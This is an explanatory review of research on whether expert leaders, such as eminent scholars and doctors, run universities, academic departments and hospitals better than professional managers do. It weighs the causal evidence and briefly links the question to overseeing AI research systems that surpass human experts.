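# Do expert leaders outperform generalist managers of specialists? The evidence and what it implies for directing AI researchers

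## What is being compared when experts and professional managers lead specialists?

The main work of hospitals, universities and research laboratories takes years to learn. Some of their leaders have spent a career doing that work, while others have spent a career managing. Should a doctor or a manager run a hospital, and should a scholar or an administrator run a university?

Boards differ on whether specialists should be led by an expert or a professional manager. In 2003 Alison Richard, an anthropologist who had spent her academic career at Yale, became head of Cambridge University. A year later John Hood, who had spent most of his career in business, became head of Oxford. The management researcher Amanda Goodall, whose work supplies much of the evidence on the question, used that pair to introduce it. In *Why Socrates Should Be in the Boardroom in Research Universities* (2010), she asked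 why two such similar institutions chose such different people. American hospitals have rarely chosen experts; doctors ran only 4 per cent of them, according to a 2009 estimate cited in *A Theory of Expert Leadership* (Goodall, 2012).

### Who counts as an expert

The core work of an organisation is the specialist activity it exists to do, such as research in a university or patient care in a hospital. An expert leader is a leader who was first an accomplished practitioner of the core work. A professional manager, or generalist, has training or experience in management but not in the core work. A hybrid leader is a practitioner of the core work who also has management training. (Usage varies on this last term. Mohmad, Lee and Bakit (2024), in *Do health-care institutions perform better under leaders with medical or non-medical backgrounds?*, apply it to doctors who carry on treating patients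 while they manage.)

Goodall describes a university board's choice of leader as a spectrum from "extreme researcher" to "extreme manager", and most candidates fall somewhere along it. Nearly all of the roughly four hundred university heads in her data had managed something before, usually as a provost, dean or director of a large research centre. Every president of the hundred top-ranked universities she examined held a doctorate, and only two had spent most of their careers in industry or government. So comparing "scholars" with "managers" in universities mostly means comparing more and less distinguished academics, nearly all with some administrative experience. A board can learn little from it about what would happen under a brilliant researcher who had never managed anything.

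Researchers studying hospitals usually draw a cruder distinction, between people with a medical degree and people without one. In their review, Mohmad and colleagues counted any leader trained in medicine as a medical leader. Goodall's definition of an expert is narrower, since she classes people who left the core work early in their careers as non-experts, alongside professional managers. A doctor who left practice at thirty for administration would count as an expert under the review's definition but not under Goodall's.

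Researchers also have to decide what counts as the core work. Goodall treats doctors as the core workers of a hospital and nurses as support staff, so a former nurse with forty years on the wards would not qualify as an expert leader of a hospital. *Expert Leaders in a Fast-Moving Environment*, by Goodall and Pogrebna, sorts Formula 1 team leaders into four kinds by their knowledge of the core work and their experience of the industry. In Goodall's account of the study, the real experts are former drivers, as opposed to managers, mechanics and engineers. But one could as easily argue that designing the car is the core work.

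### The theory of expert leadership

Goodall developed the theory of expert leadership with Agnes Bäker, an economist of organisations. In *A Theory Exploring How Expert Leaders Influence Performance in Knowledge-Intensive Organizations*, Goodall and Bäker (2014) argue that leaders matter a good deal in these organisations, and that experts need other experts to lead them. They contrast this with an older assumption that experts need little leadership because interest in the work motivates them.

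The theory has three components, which Goodall writes as a function:

EL = f(IK, IE, LC)

Goodall treats expert leadership (EL) as a function of three factors. Inherent knowledge (IK) is technical knowledge of the core work, gained through education and practice, together with high ability at it. Industry experience (IE) is the time a person has spent in the sector. Leadership capability (LC) includes management training and experience as well as innate traits such as resilience. Goodall predicts that an organisation's performance will rise with each factor, and she gives inherent knowledge the most weight. She does not specify the form of the function, so we cannot tell from the theory how much management skill would make up for a given lack of expertise, or the reverse. She does hold that being a capable general manager is not enough, and neither is being a great scientist who cannot manage.

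Because of that third component, the leader Goodall recommends knows both the work and management, and comes close to a hybrid leader. The term "expert leader" makes this easy to overlook, because it suggests a contest between people who know the work and people who know management. In *Make Your Experts Your Leaders* (2023), a piece on the website of the bookseller Porchlight, she urges firms to develop people with deep expertise and then train them to manage. Goodall and Pogrebna (2014) state the claim most carefully, saying that expert knowledge is a first-order requirement, holding management and leadership experience constant. Goodall's interviews with university heads produced four explanations for why expertise should help: credibility, knowledge of the work, the setting of standards, and the signal that an appointment sends.

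### Management as a portable skill

The rival view is that management is a separate skill, which a competent person can transfer from a supermarket to a hospital. Robert Katz made a moderate version of this argument in 1955. According to a summary by Tallinn University, he argued that more senior posts require less technical skill and more conceptual skill.

A stronger version gained ground in the 1980s with New Public Management, a set of public-sector reforms that spread through many rich countries from the late 1970s. In the standard account, the political scientist Christopher Hood (1991) traced the reforms to economic theory about incentives and choice, and to a business-style managerialism. Adherents of this managerialism held that professional management expertise was "portable" and "paramount over technical expertise", and that managers needed wide discretion to get results. Reformers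 prescribed much the same remedies for schools and hospitals, in Denmark and in New Zealand. The managerial strand was especially prominent in Britain and Australia.

In 1983, for example, the British government asked Roy Griffiths, a director of the supermarket company J Sainsbury, to examine how the National Health Service (NHS) used its staff and resources (Health Foundation, *Griffiths report on management in the NHS*). Griffiths, Bett and Bailey (1983) found teams of professional officers who had to reach consensus, each with a veto, and found nobody clearly in charge at any level. They recommended a general manager, "regardless of discipline", for every health authority and every hospital or similar unit. They thought people who told them the NHS was unlike a business greatly overstated the differences. Managers in private firms also worry about quality, budgets and motivation, they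 argued, and in many firms profit does not immediately affect large numbers of the managers below board level.

Gorsky (2013) observes in *'Searching for the people in charge'* that historians widely treat the 1980s as a watershed for the NHS, and the Griffiths inquiry as a key event in it. Griffiths and colleagues complained that nobody held the job of general manager, but they did not set out to replace doctors. They called the closer involvement of doctors critical to good local management, and the minister told Parliament that a general manager could come from any of the professions engaged in running the service (Hansard, 1983). The inquiry's argument from the likeness between hospitals and firms does not show that a manager without medical training will do the job better than a doctor.

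Goodall concedes several of the better arguments for the view that management skill is portable. Well-managed firms perform better and survive longer, and experts may have been slow to take up modern management practices. Specialists can also be narrow. A surgeon, for example, may judge preventive medicine poorly, or favour surgery when money is short. She reports that the London School of Economics never appoints its director from its own faculty, to avoid favouritism between disciplines.

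The case for professional managers is hardest to refute when it grants that expertise matters up to a point. In this version, which Goodall describes but rejects, the head of a university needs excellent managerial ability and an acceptable minimum of technical ability, and anything beyond that minimum is wasted. This disagreement can be tested by measuring whether performance keeps improving as a leader's scholarship rises above the minimum, as it should if Goodall is right, or stops improving there.

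### Which leader, at which level

"Leader" covers jobs that have little in common. A chief executive or university president appoints senior people and divides the budget, and may never look at the core work. A department head hires and promotes specialists, usually in a field close to their own. A laboratory director chooses which problems to pursue. A direct supervisor reads drafts, checks calculations and notices when somebody is stuck.

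Katz's rule and the theory of expert leadership agree that a supervisor needs to know the work, but they disagree about whether a chief executive does. Evidence that technically able supervisors have more creative teams therefore does little to decide who should run the whole organisation. Goodall acknowledges this gap when she describes the move from research teams to research organisations as a step. In the research she lists on her university profile, studies of chief executives also tend to concern the organisation's performance, while studies of direct supervisors often concern their subordinates' job satisfaction. Satisfied workers may well be more productive, as she argues, but job satisfaction is not a measure of organisational performance.

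### Why the comparison is hard

Suppose a country has ten universities. Five are rich and publish 100 important papers a year each, five are poor and publish 40 each, and who leads a university has no effect on these numbers. Eminent scholars can choose where to work and prefer rich universities, so they lead four of the rich ones and one of the poor ones, while managers lead the rest. Universities led by scholars then average 88 papers (four at 100 and one at 40), about two-thirds more than the average of 52 at universities led by managers. But a board that hired a scholar because of this difference would not increase its university's output.

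This is the selection problem. Leaders are not assigned at random, so an organisation may attract expert leaders because it is already good, rather than become good because of them. Goodall herself cites theoretical work showing that in a competitive labour market the most able leaders sort themselves into the best firms. Random assignment would solve the problem, but she accepts that nobody can assign presidents to universities by lottery. Researchers have four main substitutes for it.

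A cross-section compares different organisations at one moment. In the invented country, it produces the misleading gap of 36 papers. A researcher can narrow the gap by comparing rich universities only with other rich ones, but can adjust only for measured differences. A cross-section can show whether expert leaders and good performance go together, which is useful because finding no link would count against the theory, but it cannot show which produced the other. All eight hospital studies that Mohmad and colleagues found were cross-sections.

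A lagged panel study follows the same organisations over time and relates a leader's traits to later changes in performance. This gives the right answer in the invented country, where no university's output changes and so there is nothing to credit to the scholars. The order of events also helps, because a rise in output in 2001 cannot have caused an appointment in 1995. But suppose output was already growing by five papers a year at the rich universities and not at all at the poor ones. Average growth would then be four papers a year under scholars and one under managers, and the scholars would again get credit for growth they did not cause.

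The governing board's plans are a likely source of such trends. In Goodall's diagram of her argument, the board first adopts a long-term strategy of improving research and then picks a leader to suit it. A board with that strategy will probably also spend more on laboratories and recruit better professors, whoever the leader is. Goodall's panel study controls for the university's income and the leader's age and discipline. Controlling for income may account for part of the effect of the board's strategy, but hardly all of it.

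Researchers can also study leaders who move between organisations. If output rises wherever a certain person goes and falls back after he or she leaves, the person is probably responsible. The part of performance that follows a leader from one organisation to another is called the leader fixed effect. Economists have used this approach to study company executives, notably Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar in 2003. It deals well with permanent differences between organisations, such as wealth or reputation. It deals less well with timing, because a board may replace its leader at the bottom of a slump that was about to end anyway. A fixed effect can establish that individual leaders matter, but it does not separate a leader's expertise from other traits that follow the leader between jobs. A distinguished scholar may also be cleverer, more energetic or better connected than a professional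 manager.

Difference-in-differences uses a reform that affects some organisations before others, and compares the changes in the two groups. Suppose a law requires northern universities to appoint scholars as leaders this year and southern ones to do so three years from now. In the meantime, average output rises from 60 to 70 papers in the north and from 50 to 56 in the south. The estimated effect of the law is the north's gain of ten minus the south's gain of six, or four papers. The subtraction removes the starting gap between north and south, along with anything that raised output equally in both, such as a national increase in research funding. The estimate holds if the north would also have gained six without the law. Nobody can observe that, though similar trends in earlier years make it more believable. Where the estimate holds, this design comes closest to establishing cause. It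 measures the effect of everything the reform changed, on the organisations that it forced to change.

These differences affect how to interpret Goodall's most quotable number, her 2012 suggestion that expert leadership might account for 15 to 20 per cent of organisational performance. She drew the figure from simple cross-sections with few controls and from regressions on data over time, so it is safer to read it as the size of an association than as what a board would gain by changing its leader.

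### Knowing the work, and knowing it as well as the staff

Most writing on the subject doesn't separate whether a leader knows the core work at all from whether the leader knows it as well as the people he or she leads. Hospital studies usually compare doctors with everybody else, which tests only whether leaders know the work at all. Goodall proposes a much higher standard, that a leader should be at least as able in the core work as the best core workers or, in another formulation, should match the top tenth of them. She relaxes this standard for easier work, since a Nobel laureate in charge may benefit a laboratory at the frontier but probably not one that runs simple tests.

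Hardly any leader of a large organisation could meet that standard in every field. A chemist who runs a university knows less history than its junior historians, and a surgeon who runs a hospital could not take over the psychiatric ward. Citation counts do not measure this gap, because they rank university heads against one another and not against their own professors. The theory also conflicts with itself here, because Goodall expects outstanding experts to be more willing than others to hire people better than themselves, and a leader who does so consistently will soon be less expert than the best of the staff.

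Such a leader still knows the field, can follow an argument in it and can often tell good work from bad. An outclassed leader is in a much weaker position, unable to do the subordinates' work or to check most of it without help. The difference matters for AI researchers, meaning AI systems that carry out research tasks. Once these systems do research better than any human, even the most accomplished scientist will know the work, but not as well as the systems do.

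## Do universities and departments improve under leading scholars?

Universities with better research tend to be led by more distinguished scholars. Goodall (2006), in *Should top universities be led by top researchers and are they?*, counted by hand the lifetime citations of the leaders of the world's top 100 universities and adjusted the totals for discipline. She later showed in a VoxEU column that when the universities were split by rank into five groups of twenty, average adjusted citations fell with each step down the ranking. She found the same pattern among business school deans.

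Like any cross-section, this one cannot establish that scholars make universities better, and Goodall treats it only as a test her idea had to pass. Her stronger evidence comes from universities and departments she followed over time.

### British universities, 1992 to 2001

Britain suited such a study because every few years its government had panels of academics grade the research of university departments, and used the grades to share out research money. A department could win a top grade in this Research Assessment Exercise only if almost all its staff were doing excellent work. Goodall (2009), in *Highly Cited Leaders and the Performance of Research Universities*, followed 55 established research universities through the exercises of 1992, 1996 and 2001. She gathered citations for the 157 vice chancellors (the usual British title for a university's head) who had led them over roughly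 twenty years. She measured performance by the number of departments with one of the top three grades. The average university had 5.8 such departments in 1992, 6.1 in 1996 and 9.6 in 2001.

Physicists collect far more citations than historians, so Goodall divided each head's lifetime total by a benchmark for the field, which marks roughly its 250 most cited authors. The benchmark is 1,832 citations in physics, 169 in economics and 35 in the humanities. No published benchmark existed for the humanities, so she estimated one by scaling down the social sciences figure. A physicist with 18,320 citations and a historian with 350 would both score 10. The average head in 1992 scored about 5.

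The five universities that gained the most top-rated departments between 1992 and 2001 were Cardiff, Bristol, Southampton, Sheffield and York. Their heads had an average score of 13.6, compared with 3.1 for the heads of the five that gained least. Bristol's vice chancellor, the mathematician John Kingman, appointed the geographer Nigel Thrift. Thrift chaired the university's research assessment panel from 1997 to 2001, when Bristol improved most. It is hard to say how much credit each man deserves.

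Goodall then ran regressions, which estimate how much performance differs with each extra point on the head's score while holding other measured factors constant. She first looked at the number of top-rated departments four to nine years after she observed the head. Each extra point was associated with 0.3 to 0.5 more top-rated departments, or 0.2 to 0.3 more after she controlled for the university's income and the head's age and discipline. These regressions still compare rich universities with poor ones, and income accounted for most of the variation they explained. Her regressions on the change in each university's number of top-rated departments are more informative, because lasting differences such as size and wealth largely cancel out.

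| Change in top-rated departments | Head's score taken from | Extra departments per point, no controls | Extra departments per point, full controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 to 1996 | 1992 | 0.13 (3.43) | 0.12 (2.90) |
| 1996 to 2001 | 1996 | 0.08 (1.03) | 0.04 (0.40) |
| 1992 to 2001 | average of 1990–94 | 0.24 (3.27) | 0.22 (2.72) |

The figures in brackets are t-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error), and a value of about 2 or more is conventionally considered statistically significant. The estimates without controls imply that, over the nine years, a university whose head scored 0 would gain about 2.6 top-rated departments and one whose head scored 10 would gain about 5. That difference is sizeable compared with the average gain of 3.8, although the head's score accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation in gains. Goodall lacked separate income figures for eight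 University of London colleges, so the estimates with controls presumably use fewer than the 55 universities that her tables report.

The result for 1996 to 2001 is a problem for her argument. She suggests that leaders need longer than five years to change a university, but four years were enough in the earlier period. The nine-year result doesn't independently confirm the four-year one, because it includes the same four years, and roughly half of the nine-year difference had already appeared by 1996.

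The grading scale also changed after 1992. Goodall's top three grades were all forms of a 5 in 1992, but in 1996 and 2001 two of the three were forms of a higher grade, 5-star. Only the period from 1996 to 2001 had the same scale at both ends, and it showed no significant effect. Goodall reports that her results hold when she counts every grade in the fives, which makes them less likely to depend on her choice of cutoff but doesn't explain why the link weakened after 1996.

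### Economics departments in the United States

A head of department has more chance than a vice chancellor to affect what researchers publish, because the head hires them and runs daily operations. *Do Economics Departments Improve After They Appoint a Top Scholar as Chairperson?* (Goodall, McDowell and Singell, 2017) covers 169 heads of 58 economics departments at American research universities between 1995 and 2010.

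They measured a department's output as its share of everything that US economics departments published in 11 selective journals, including the *American Economic Review* and *Econometrica*. They gave more weight to longer articles and higher-impact journals, split the credit between co-authors, and smoothed the figures over three years. For a head who served from 2001 to 2004, they subtracted the department's share in 2001 from its share in each year from 2002 to 2005. They measured the head's standing by the number of citations to his or her five most cited articles from before the appointment.

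Departments improved more under more cited heads, but each further citation counted for less. In the simplest version of the regression, where C is the head's citations, the relationship is:

change in share = 0.0687 × (C ÷ 1,000) − 0.0232 × (C² ÷ 10,000,000)

The result is in percentage points, relative to an otherwise similar department whose head had no citations. Putting in some values gives the following.

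| Head's citations | First term | Second term | Estimated change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.069 | 0.002 | +0.07 |
| 3,531 (the average) | 0.243 | 0.029 | +0.21 |
| 5,000 | 0.344 | 0.058 | +0.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.687 | 0.232 | +0.46 |
| 14,806 (the peak) | 1.017 | 0.509 | +0.51 |
| 20,000 | 1.374 | 0.928 | +0.45 |
| 31,323 (the highest in the data) | 2.152 | 2.276 | −0.12 |

The curve peaks where one more citation adds as much through the first term as it subtracts through the second. If C is the number of citations, this happens when 0.0687 ÷ 1,000 = 2 × 0.0232 × C ÷ 10,000,000, so C = 14,806.

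The average department began a head's term with 1.53 per cent of the publications. On this curve, having a head with 5,000 citations instead of 1,000 would add 0.22 percentage points, or about a seventh of that share. Going from 5,000 to 10,000 citations would add only another 0.17 points. Goodall and her co-authors estimate that a department improves by about half a standard deviation when its head's citations are one standard deviation higher. That is roughly right for a rise from zero, but the same rise from the average head's citations would improve the department by about a third of a standard deviation.

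There is little reason to trust the downward part of the curve. Only 11 of the 169 heads had more citations than the peak, and for the most cited of them the formula predicts a worse result than for a head nobody had ever cited. A quadratic curve has to fall as steeply as it rose, regardless of what the few heads at the far end were like. The paper calls diminishing returns a more natural reading of the result than a real turning point, and with its fullest set of controls the peak moved to about 18,000 citations.

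The figure of 14,800 also depends on the year of the citation count. An earlier version of the study, *Leadership and the Research Productivity of University Departments* (Goodall, McDowell and Singell, 2014), used citation totals from 2012 and found an average of 2,153 and a peak near 9,100. In the 2016 count, both figures were almost two-thirds higher. The peak is about 4.2 times the average in each version, so the shape of the curve is fairly stable, but a dean could not use either peak figure as a target when comparing candidates.

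### Why citations and not publications?

Goodall and her co-authors thought a head's productivity might matter, so they added each head's total publications to the regression. The number of publications had no significant relation to later improvement, and the result for citations barely changed. They concluded that other scholars' recognition of the head's work matters, rather than the amount of work.

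Their publication measure already allowed for length, co-authors and the standing of the journal. But as Goodall had argued in her university study, a journal's standing is a poor guide to any one article, because many highly cited articles appear outside the leading journals. Two economists can have the same publication total when one has written thirty competent papers and the other a few that changed the field. If a head helps mainly by judging which people and problems are promising, or by attracting good recruits, the second economist would probably make the better head. The paper cites a study of evolutionary biology departments in which the arrival of a star drew in other strong scientists, but it does not claim to explain why citations are the better predictor.

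Citations may predict improvement partly because the counts include citations made after the improvement happened. The publication totals stop at the year of observation, but the citation counts run to 2016. For someone appointed in 1996, that includes twenty years of later citations, some of them probably from colleagues and former students in a department that was doing well.

The authors reply that they had no practical way to recover the citation totals at each appointment. They expect the late count to mislead only in the rare case of a breakthrough that other scholars took many years to notice. They add that the later count is the better measure if a person's ability becomes clear only after decades, as it may. That is a fair defence if the aim is to explain the past, but a dean choosing a head can use only the citations that exist at the time. The objection is weaker against the British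 study, for which Goodall counted citations in October 2005, because she found that heads collect about 95 per cent of their citations before they take the job.

### Did the scholars cause the improvement?

Goodall checked the British results in two ways. She first controlled for how many top-rated departments each university had in 1992, and found that universities with the most room to improve were not driving the result. She then tested for reverse causation by checking whether universities that performed well in 1992 had more highly cited heads in 2001. She found no significant link (coefficient 0.035, t-statistic 0.80) and took this as evidence against the view that good universities simply attract eminent scholars.

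The second check is weaker than it looks. The 2001 heads include the sociologist Anthony Giddens, then director of the London School of Economics, whose score works out at about 156, against an average of 4.4 for the other 54. The check uses 2001 scores, and the coefficient Goodall reports fits their spread only if Giddens is included. A score so far from the rest can hide a clear relationship among the others. Goodall notes that he cannot affect her main results, which use scores from the early and middle 1990s.

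The economics study better addresses the possibility that eminent scholars might agree to lead only departments already on the rise, because it controls for each department's own trend over the whole period. The coefficient on citations fell only slightly, from 0.0887 to 0.0813, when the study added these trends along with controls for the university's revenue and the department's size. Eminent heads also have less chance to sort themselves into the best departments than eminent presidents have to sort themselves into the best universities, because of how departments choose their heads. Many academics see the job as a burden and take it because a dean persuades them or because it is their turn. Administrators quite often pick people whose research has slowed, though less often at the leading research universities.

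Some doubts remain. A straight-line trend will miss a department whose performance changed at about the time of the appointment, perhaps because a new dean had given it money to hire. The previous head's citations also predicted improvement under the current one. That could be a delayed effect of the predecessor's hiring, or certain departments may habitually choose cited heads and do well for other reasons. The improvement may also come too soon to be the current head's doing, since the average observation is about three years into a head's term, when many of the articles reaching print will be ones that staff began before the head took over. Finally, the data exclude heads who served less than two years, so any who failed quickly are missing.

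Goodall and her co-authors caution that the pattern does not prove causation. In the British study, Goodall acknowledges that she could not fully test whether changing the leader changes performance, because she lacked citation data for earlier heads. Her regressions relate a university's improvement to whoever led it in the early or mid-1990s, and some of those leaders had already been in office for years. The evidence would be more convincing if it showed the same university improving faster after a better scholar took over and more slowly after a lesser one did.

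### Does changing the head change anything?

Glynis Breakwell, then vice chancellor of Bath and one of the heads Goodall had interviewed, and the psychologist Michelle Tytherleigh came closer to that comparison in *University leaders and university performance in the United Kingdom* (2010). They studied 147 vice chancellors who served at some point between 1999 and 2004, leaving out Scotland but including the former polytechnics that had become universities in 1992 or later. Universities that changed their head during the period showed no significant difference from those that did not in how their research income, total income, entry standards or completion rates changed.

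Breakwell and Tytherleigh suspect that Goodall's link reflects selective recruitment, with universities choosing heads who match their existing standing. Some of their other findings fit that reading. Two-thirds of the heads of older universities had come from another post in an older university, and a similar share of the heads of newer ones had come from a newer one. Universities that performed better also paid their vice chancellors more. Research grades were extremely stable, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between 1996 and 2001, which leaves little movement for any leader to explain. (Mixing older universities with former polytechnics raises that figure, because the gap between the two groups was wide and lasting.)

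However, their comparison could easily miss the effect Goodall describes. If ten universities replaced a lesser scholar with a better one and each gained two top-rated departments, while ten others did the opposite and each lost two, the average effect of changing heads would be zero, even though the choice of head mattered at all twenty. Breakwell and Tytherleigh had no citation data, and their nearest measure of distinction was whether the person held a fellowship of any kind, which correlated weakly (0.17) with research income. They also acknowledge that they could not tie changes in performance to the date a new head arrived, and so may have underestimated the effect. Their null result is evidence against the idea that a new vice chancellor usually transforms a university within a few years, but much weaker evidence against the idea that better scholars make better vice chancellors.

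### Management practices in departments

A department head's skill as a manager may matter as well as their scholarship. Goodall and colleagues summarise a 2013 study in which John McCormack, Carol Propper and Sarah Smith interviewed 248 heads of business, computer science, psychology and English departments at 112 British universities, and scored each department's practices with a method economists had developed to compare how firms are managed. Departments with better practices did better in research and teaching, at old and new universities, and differences in resources did not explain the result. The department's own practices mattered more than those of the central human resources office. In Australia, Maarja Beerkens found that universities with more intensive systems for managing research produced more of it.

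These findings are compatible with Goodall's. According to the 2014 version of the economics study, the practices that mattered most in Britain concerned recruitment, retention and promotion. A respected scholar may well be better at these, but a less eminent head might learn to do them well too. Goodall and her co-authors controlled for the head's experience, measured as years since the doctorate, but had no measure of how well the heads managed. So they cannot say whether a highly cited head who recruits badly does any good, or whether a department could get most of the benefit from an ordinary scholar with sound hiring practices.

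### Scholars against scholars, and a few outsiders

All the heads in the economics study were academics, as were nearly all of those in the British study, where two of the 55 universities had a non-academic head in the 1990s and four did after 2000. Goodall still concluded that specialists rather than generalists should lead such organisations. Newman (2007), in *Scholar v-cs score best*, quoted her as saying that research universities "need more than managers to lead them". That may be true, but her data included too few managers to test it.

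Her results give some support to her side of the narrower dispute over whether scholarship still helps above an acceptable minimum. In the economics departments, improvement kept rising with the head's citations well past the average, though by smaller and smaller amounts.

In more recent British data, the few universities whose heads came from outside higher education did well. *Who leads our universities?* (Harrison and Freeman, 2025) covered 153 vice chancellors in post in February 2025 and compared each university's league-table position when its head took over with its latest one. Only eight had come directly from a job outside higher education. Their universities rose by about one place on average in the *Complete University Guide*, and by between five and ten places in the *Guardian*'s table, which gives more weight to teaching. The size of the *Guardian* gain depends on how much extra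 credit is given for gains near the top. These were the best or nearly the best results for any group. Universities whose heads came from the Russell Group, an association of research-intensive universities, tended to slip.

Harrison and Freeman call their analysis exploratory, and it is much weaker than Goodall's. The group had eight people or fewer, so one or two large rises could produce the whole result. The two league tables also gave conflicting results on whether internal or external candidates did better, which suggests that much of the variation is noise. In *Non-academic v-cs ‘oversee biggest improvements in performance’* (2025), Harrison and Freeman told Times Higher Education that struggling universities may be more willing to risk appointing an unusual candidate and also have more room to rise. They thought their weighting corrected for some of this. Harrison is also a partner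 at GatenbySanderson, a recruitment firm that works with universities and supplied the original data.

Harrison and Freeman classified people by their last job and did not measure their scholarship, so their outsiders were not necessarily professional managers. Lawrence Summers became president of Harvard after many years in Washington, so they might well have counted him as an outsider, yet he was among the most distinguished scholars to lead a top-100 university. Audiences often cite him to Goodall as a top scholar who failed as a leader. She replied in her VoxEU column that his time in politics may have left him out of touch with academic norms, and that he may not have managed people well.

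## Do hospitals perform better when doctors run them?

Doctors run few American hospitals, but they run a large share of the most highly rated ones. Goodall (2011), in *Physician-leaders and hospital performance*, identified the chief executives of the top 100 hospitals in each of three fields, cancer, heart treatment and digestive disorders, using the 2009 "Best Hospitals" ranking in *US News and World Report*. She counted anyone with a medical degree as a doctor. Doctors ran 51 of the cancer hospitals, 37 of the heart hospitals and 34 of the digestive ones. They also ran 16 of the 21 hospitals on the magazine's Honor Roll, which lists hospitals that did well in at least six specialties.

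Three of the chief executives without a medical degree were nurses, but the study still comes closer than the university research to comparing experts with professional managers.

The magazine gave each hospital a score out of 100 in each specialty. Resources such as nurses and equipment counted for 30 per cent of the score. Death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were, and the hospital's reputation among specialists each counted for about a third. Patient safety made up the last 5 per cent. Hospitals with a doctor in charge scored 8 to 9 points more than the others. Goodall wrote in an article for VoxEU that they scored about 25 per cent higher than the average hospital.

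That percentage depends heavily on the comparison. Cancer hospitals led by doctors averaged 31.6 points, and those led by managers averaged 23.6. The doctors' hospitals therefore scored 34 per cent higher than the managers' hospitals, but only 13 per cent higher than the whole list's average of 28.0.

A few outstanding hospitals probably account for much of the gap. Scores varied much less among cancer hospitals run by managers, with a standard deviation of 4.2, than among those run by doctors, with a standard deviation of 16.3. But the advantage of doctor-run hospitals doesn't depend on a few very high scores. It held when Goodall compared hospitals by rank instead of score, and doctors ran 33 of the top 50 cancer hospitals, compared with 18 of the next 50. It also held when she excluded hospitals that appeared in more than one of the three lists, which removed the famous institutions that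 are good at nearly everything.

### What a top-100 list can show

A list of a hundred top hospitals leaves out most hospitals in the country. The magazine assessed 4,861 hospitals and found 1,859 eligible for this kind of score in at least one specialty. To qualify, a hospital needed either links to a medical school, many beds or advanced equipment, and it also had to treat enough complex cases. Goodall was therefore comparing very good hospitals with outstanding ones, so we can learn little from her results about ordinary local hospitals. If managers run most of the weak hospitals, the gap between doctor-run and manager-run hospitals will be larger across the country than within the list.

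The list does show that the boards of the highest-scoring hospitals chose doctors more often. Goodall argues that this preference is interesting because wealth and status give these boards the widest choice of candidates. They may well choose wisely, but a leading hospital also has more eminent doctors to promote, and doctors who want to be chief executives may prefer to work there. Goodall accepts that top hospitals and doctors may seek each other out. She writes that her findings "do not prove that doctors make more effective leaders than professional managers", and she calls for studies that follow hospitals over time.

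Another problem is that about a third of each hospital's score depended on specialists' opinions of it. Specialists may think more highly of a hospital run by a distinguished colleague, which could raise its score even if patients' care did not improve. Other researchers have found that the magazine's rankings agree only imperfectly with Hospital Compare, a US government guide to the quality of hospital care. Goodall found that the number of beds did not explain her result, but a hospital's income or its ties to a medical school might. Whether the chief executive was a doctor accounted for only 9 per cent of the variation in cancer scores.

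Tasi, Keswani and Bozic (2017), in *Does physician leadership affect hospital quality, operational efficiency, and financial performance?*, avoided one of these limits by studying the 115 largest US hospitals, whatever their rank. In 2015 the hospitals in doctor-led systems had higher quality ratings in every specialty. Their beds were in use for more days of the year, but their revenue and profit margins were about the same as other hospitals'. These results make it less likely that Goodall's finding came from looking only at top-ranked hospitals. However, Tasi and colleagues took their quality ratings from the same magazine, so any bias in the reputation survey would affect both studies. Higher bed use is also an ambiguous sign of efficiency, since a hospital can fill its beds by treating more patients or by keeping each patient longer.

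### Counting the studies

Mohmad and colleagues searched for quantitative studies from 2000 to 2022 that compared hospitals under medical and non-medical leaders, and found only eight. Four reported better performance under medical leaders, one reported worse performance, one found no difference and two had mixed results. This count seems to favor medical leaders, but all eight studies were cross-sectional, and because the review did not assess their quality, weak and strong studies count equally.

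The study from the Arab world, which found that hospitals run by doctors performed worse, is one of the weak ones. It measured performance by a ranking of hospitals' websites, based on the number of outside links to each site, pages on it, documents posted there and the hospital's publications in Google Scholar. The ranking didn't measure patient care, and a hospital could raise its position by uploading old newsletters. At most, the study suggests that hospitals run by doctors have a smaller web presence.

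The study that found no difference deserves more attention because of what it measured. It compared net income, patients' ratings of their experience and death rates. The last two are closer to a hospital's purpose than web links are, and they do not depend on what other doctors think of the hospital. But a cross-sectional study can still miss a real difference, for instance if doctors tend to run hospitals with sicker patients and the researchers do not fully adjust for that.

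An earlier review, Sarto and Veronesi's *Clinical leadership and hospital performance* (2016), reached a more confident conclusion. It covered 19 quantitative studies from 1993 to 2015, most of them American, and concluded that the evidence "overwhelmingly" supported a greater role for clinicians, a term that can include nurses as well as doctors. About 84 per cent of the studies were cross-sectional. Sarto and Veronesi had contributed to four of the 19, so they were partly judging their own work.

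Most of the 19 studies were about boards, and only four were about chief executives. One of those four was Goodall's, and another, by Goodall and colleagues, found that doctors ran all ten of the top-ranked psychiatric hospitals in the United States. An Italian study found better care but weaker finances under medical chief executives, and a simulation found no significant difference in how well medically and managerially educated executives made decisions about quality. So the review supports having a doctor as chief executive much less than its overall conclusion suggests.

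*Medical leadership, a systematic narrative review* (Clay-Williams and colleagues, 2017), published between these two reviews, found few studies that directly compared medical and non-medical managers. It found modest support for including doctors on boards. The three reviews draw on overlapping studies, so their broad agreement should not count as three separate confirmations.

### Better care, but not always better finances

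The evidence favours doctors more consistently on quality of care than on financial performance. In the one German study that Mohmad and colleagues included, the overall results were mixed, and hospitals under medical leaders did worse financially. In the largest study in Sarto and Veronesi's review, which covered 1,220 American hospitals, Succi and Alexander found higher operating costs per admission where doctors were more involved in management and governance.

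Other studies suggest the opposite. Goes and Zhan followed 300 American hospitals over time, which few researchers in this field have done. They found higher bed occupancy and higher operating margins where doctors had a larger role in governance. In England, hospital boards with more clinicians received better ratings for managing their finances.

Sarto and Veronesi found several explanations in the literature for the unfavourable results. Doctors may protect clinical priorities at the expense of the budget, or lack training in management and accounting. But colleagues may accept a cheaper way of treating patients more readily when a doctor proposes it, because they worry less that it will harm patients.

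If doctors do put clinical priorities first, some of their apparent advantage in quality may reflect higher spending. Nearly a third of the *US News* score measures resources. Kuntz and Scholtes studied 604 German hospitals, using the number of staff per patient as their measure of clinical quality, and found more staff where the medical director worked full-time or was heavily involved. More nurses may well make care safer, but they also cost money. A chief executive who spends more on staff has chosen a different balance between care and cost, and we would need to know what else the money could have bought before saying that the hospital was better run.

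### Doctors on boards and among managers

In England, the board's background seems to matter more than the chief executive's. Veronesi, Kirkpatrick and Vallascas studied 102 hospital trusts (public bodies that run one or more hospitals) in 2013. Sarto and Veronesi report that the study found better quality ratings where clinicians made up more of the board, but no significant link between quality and whether the chief executive had a clinical background.

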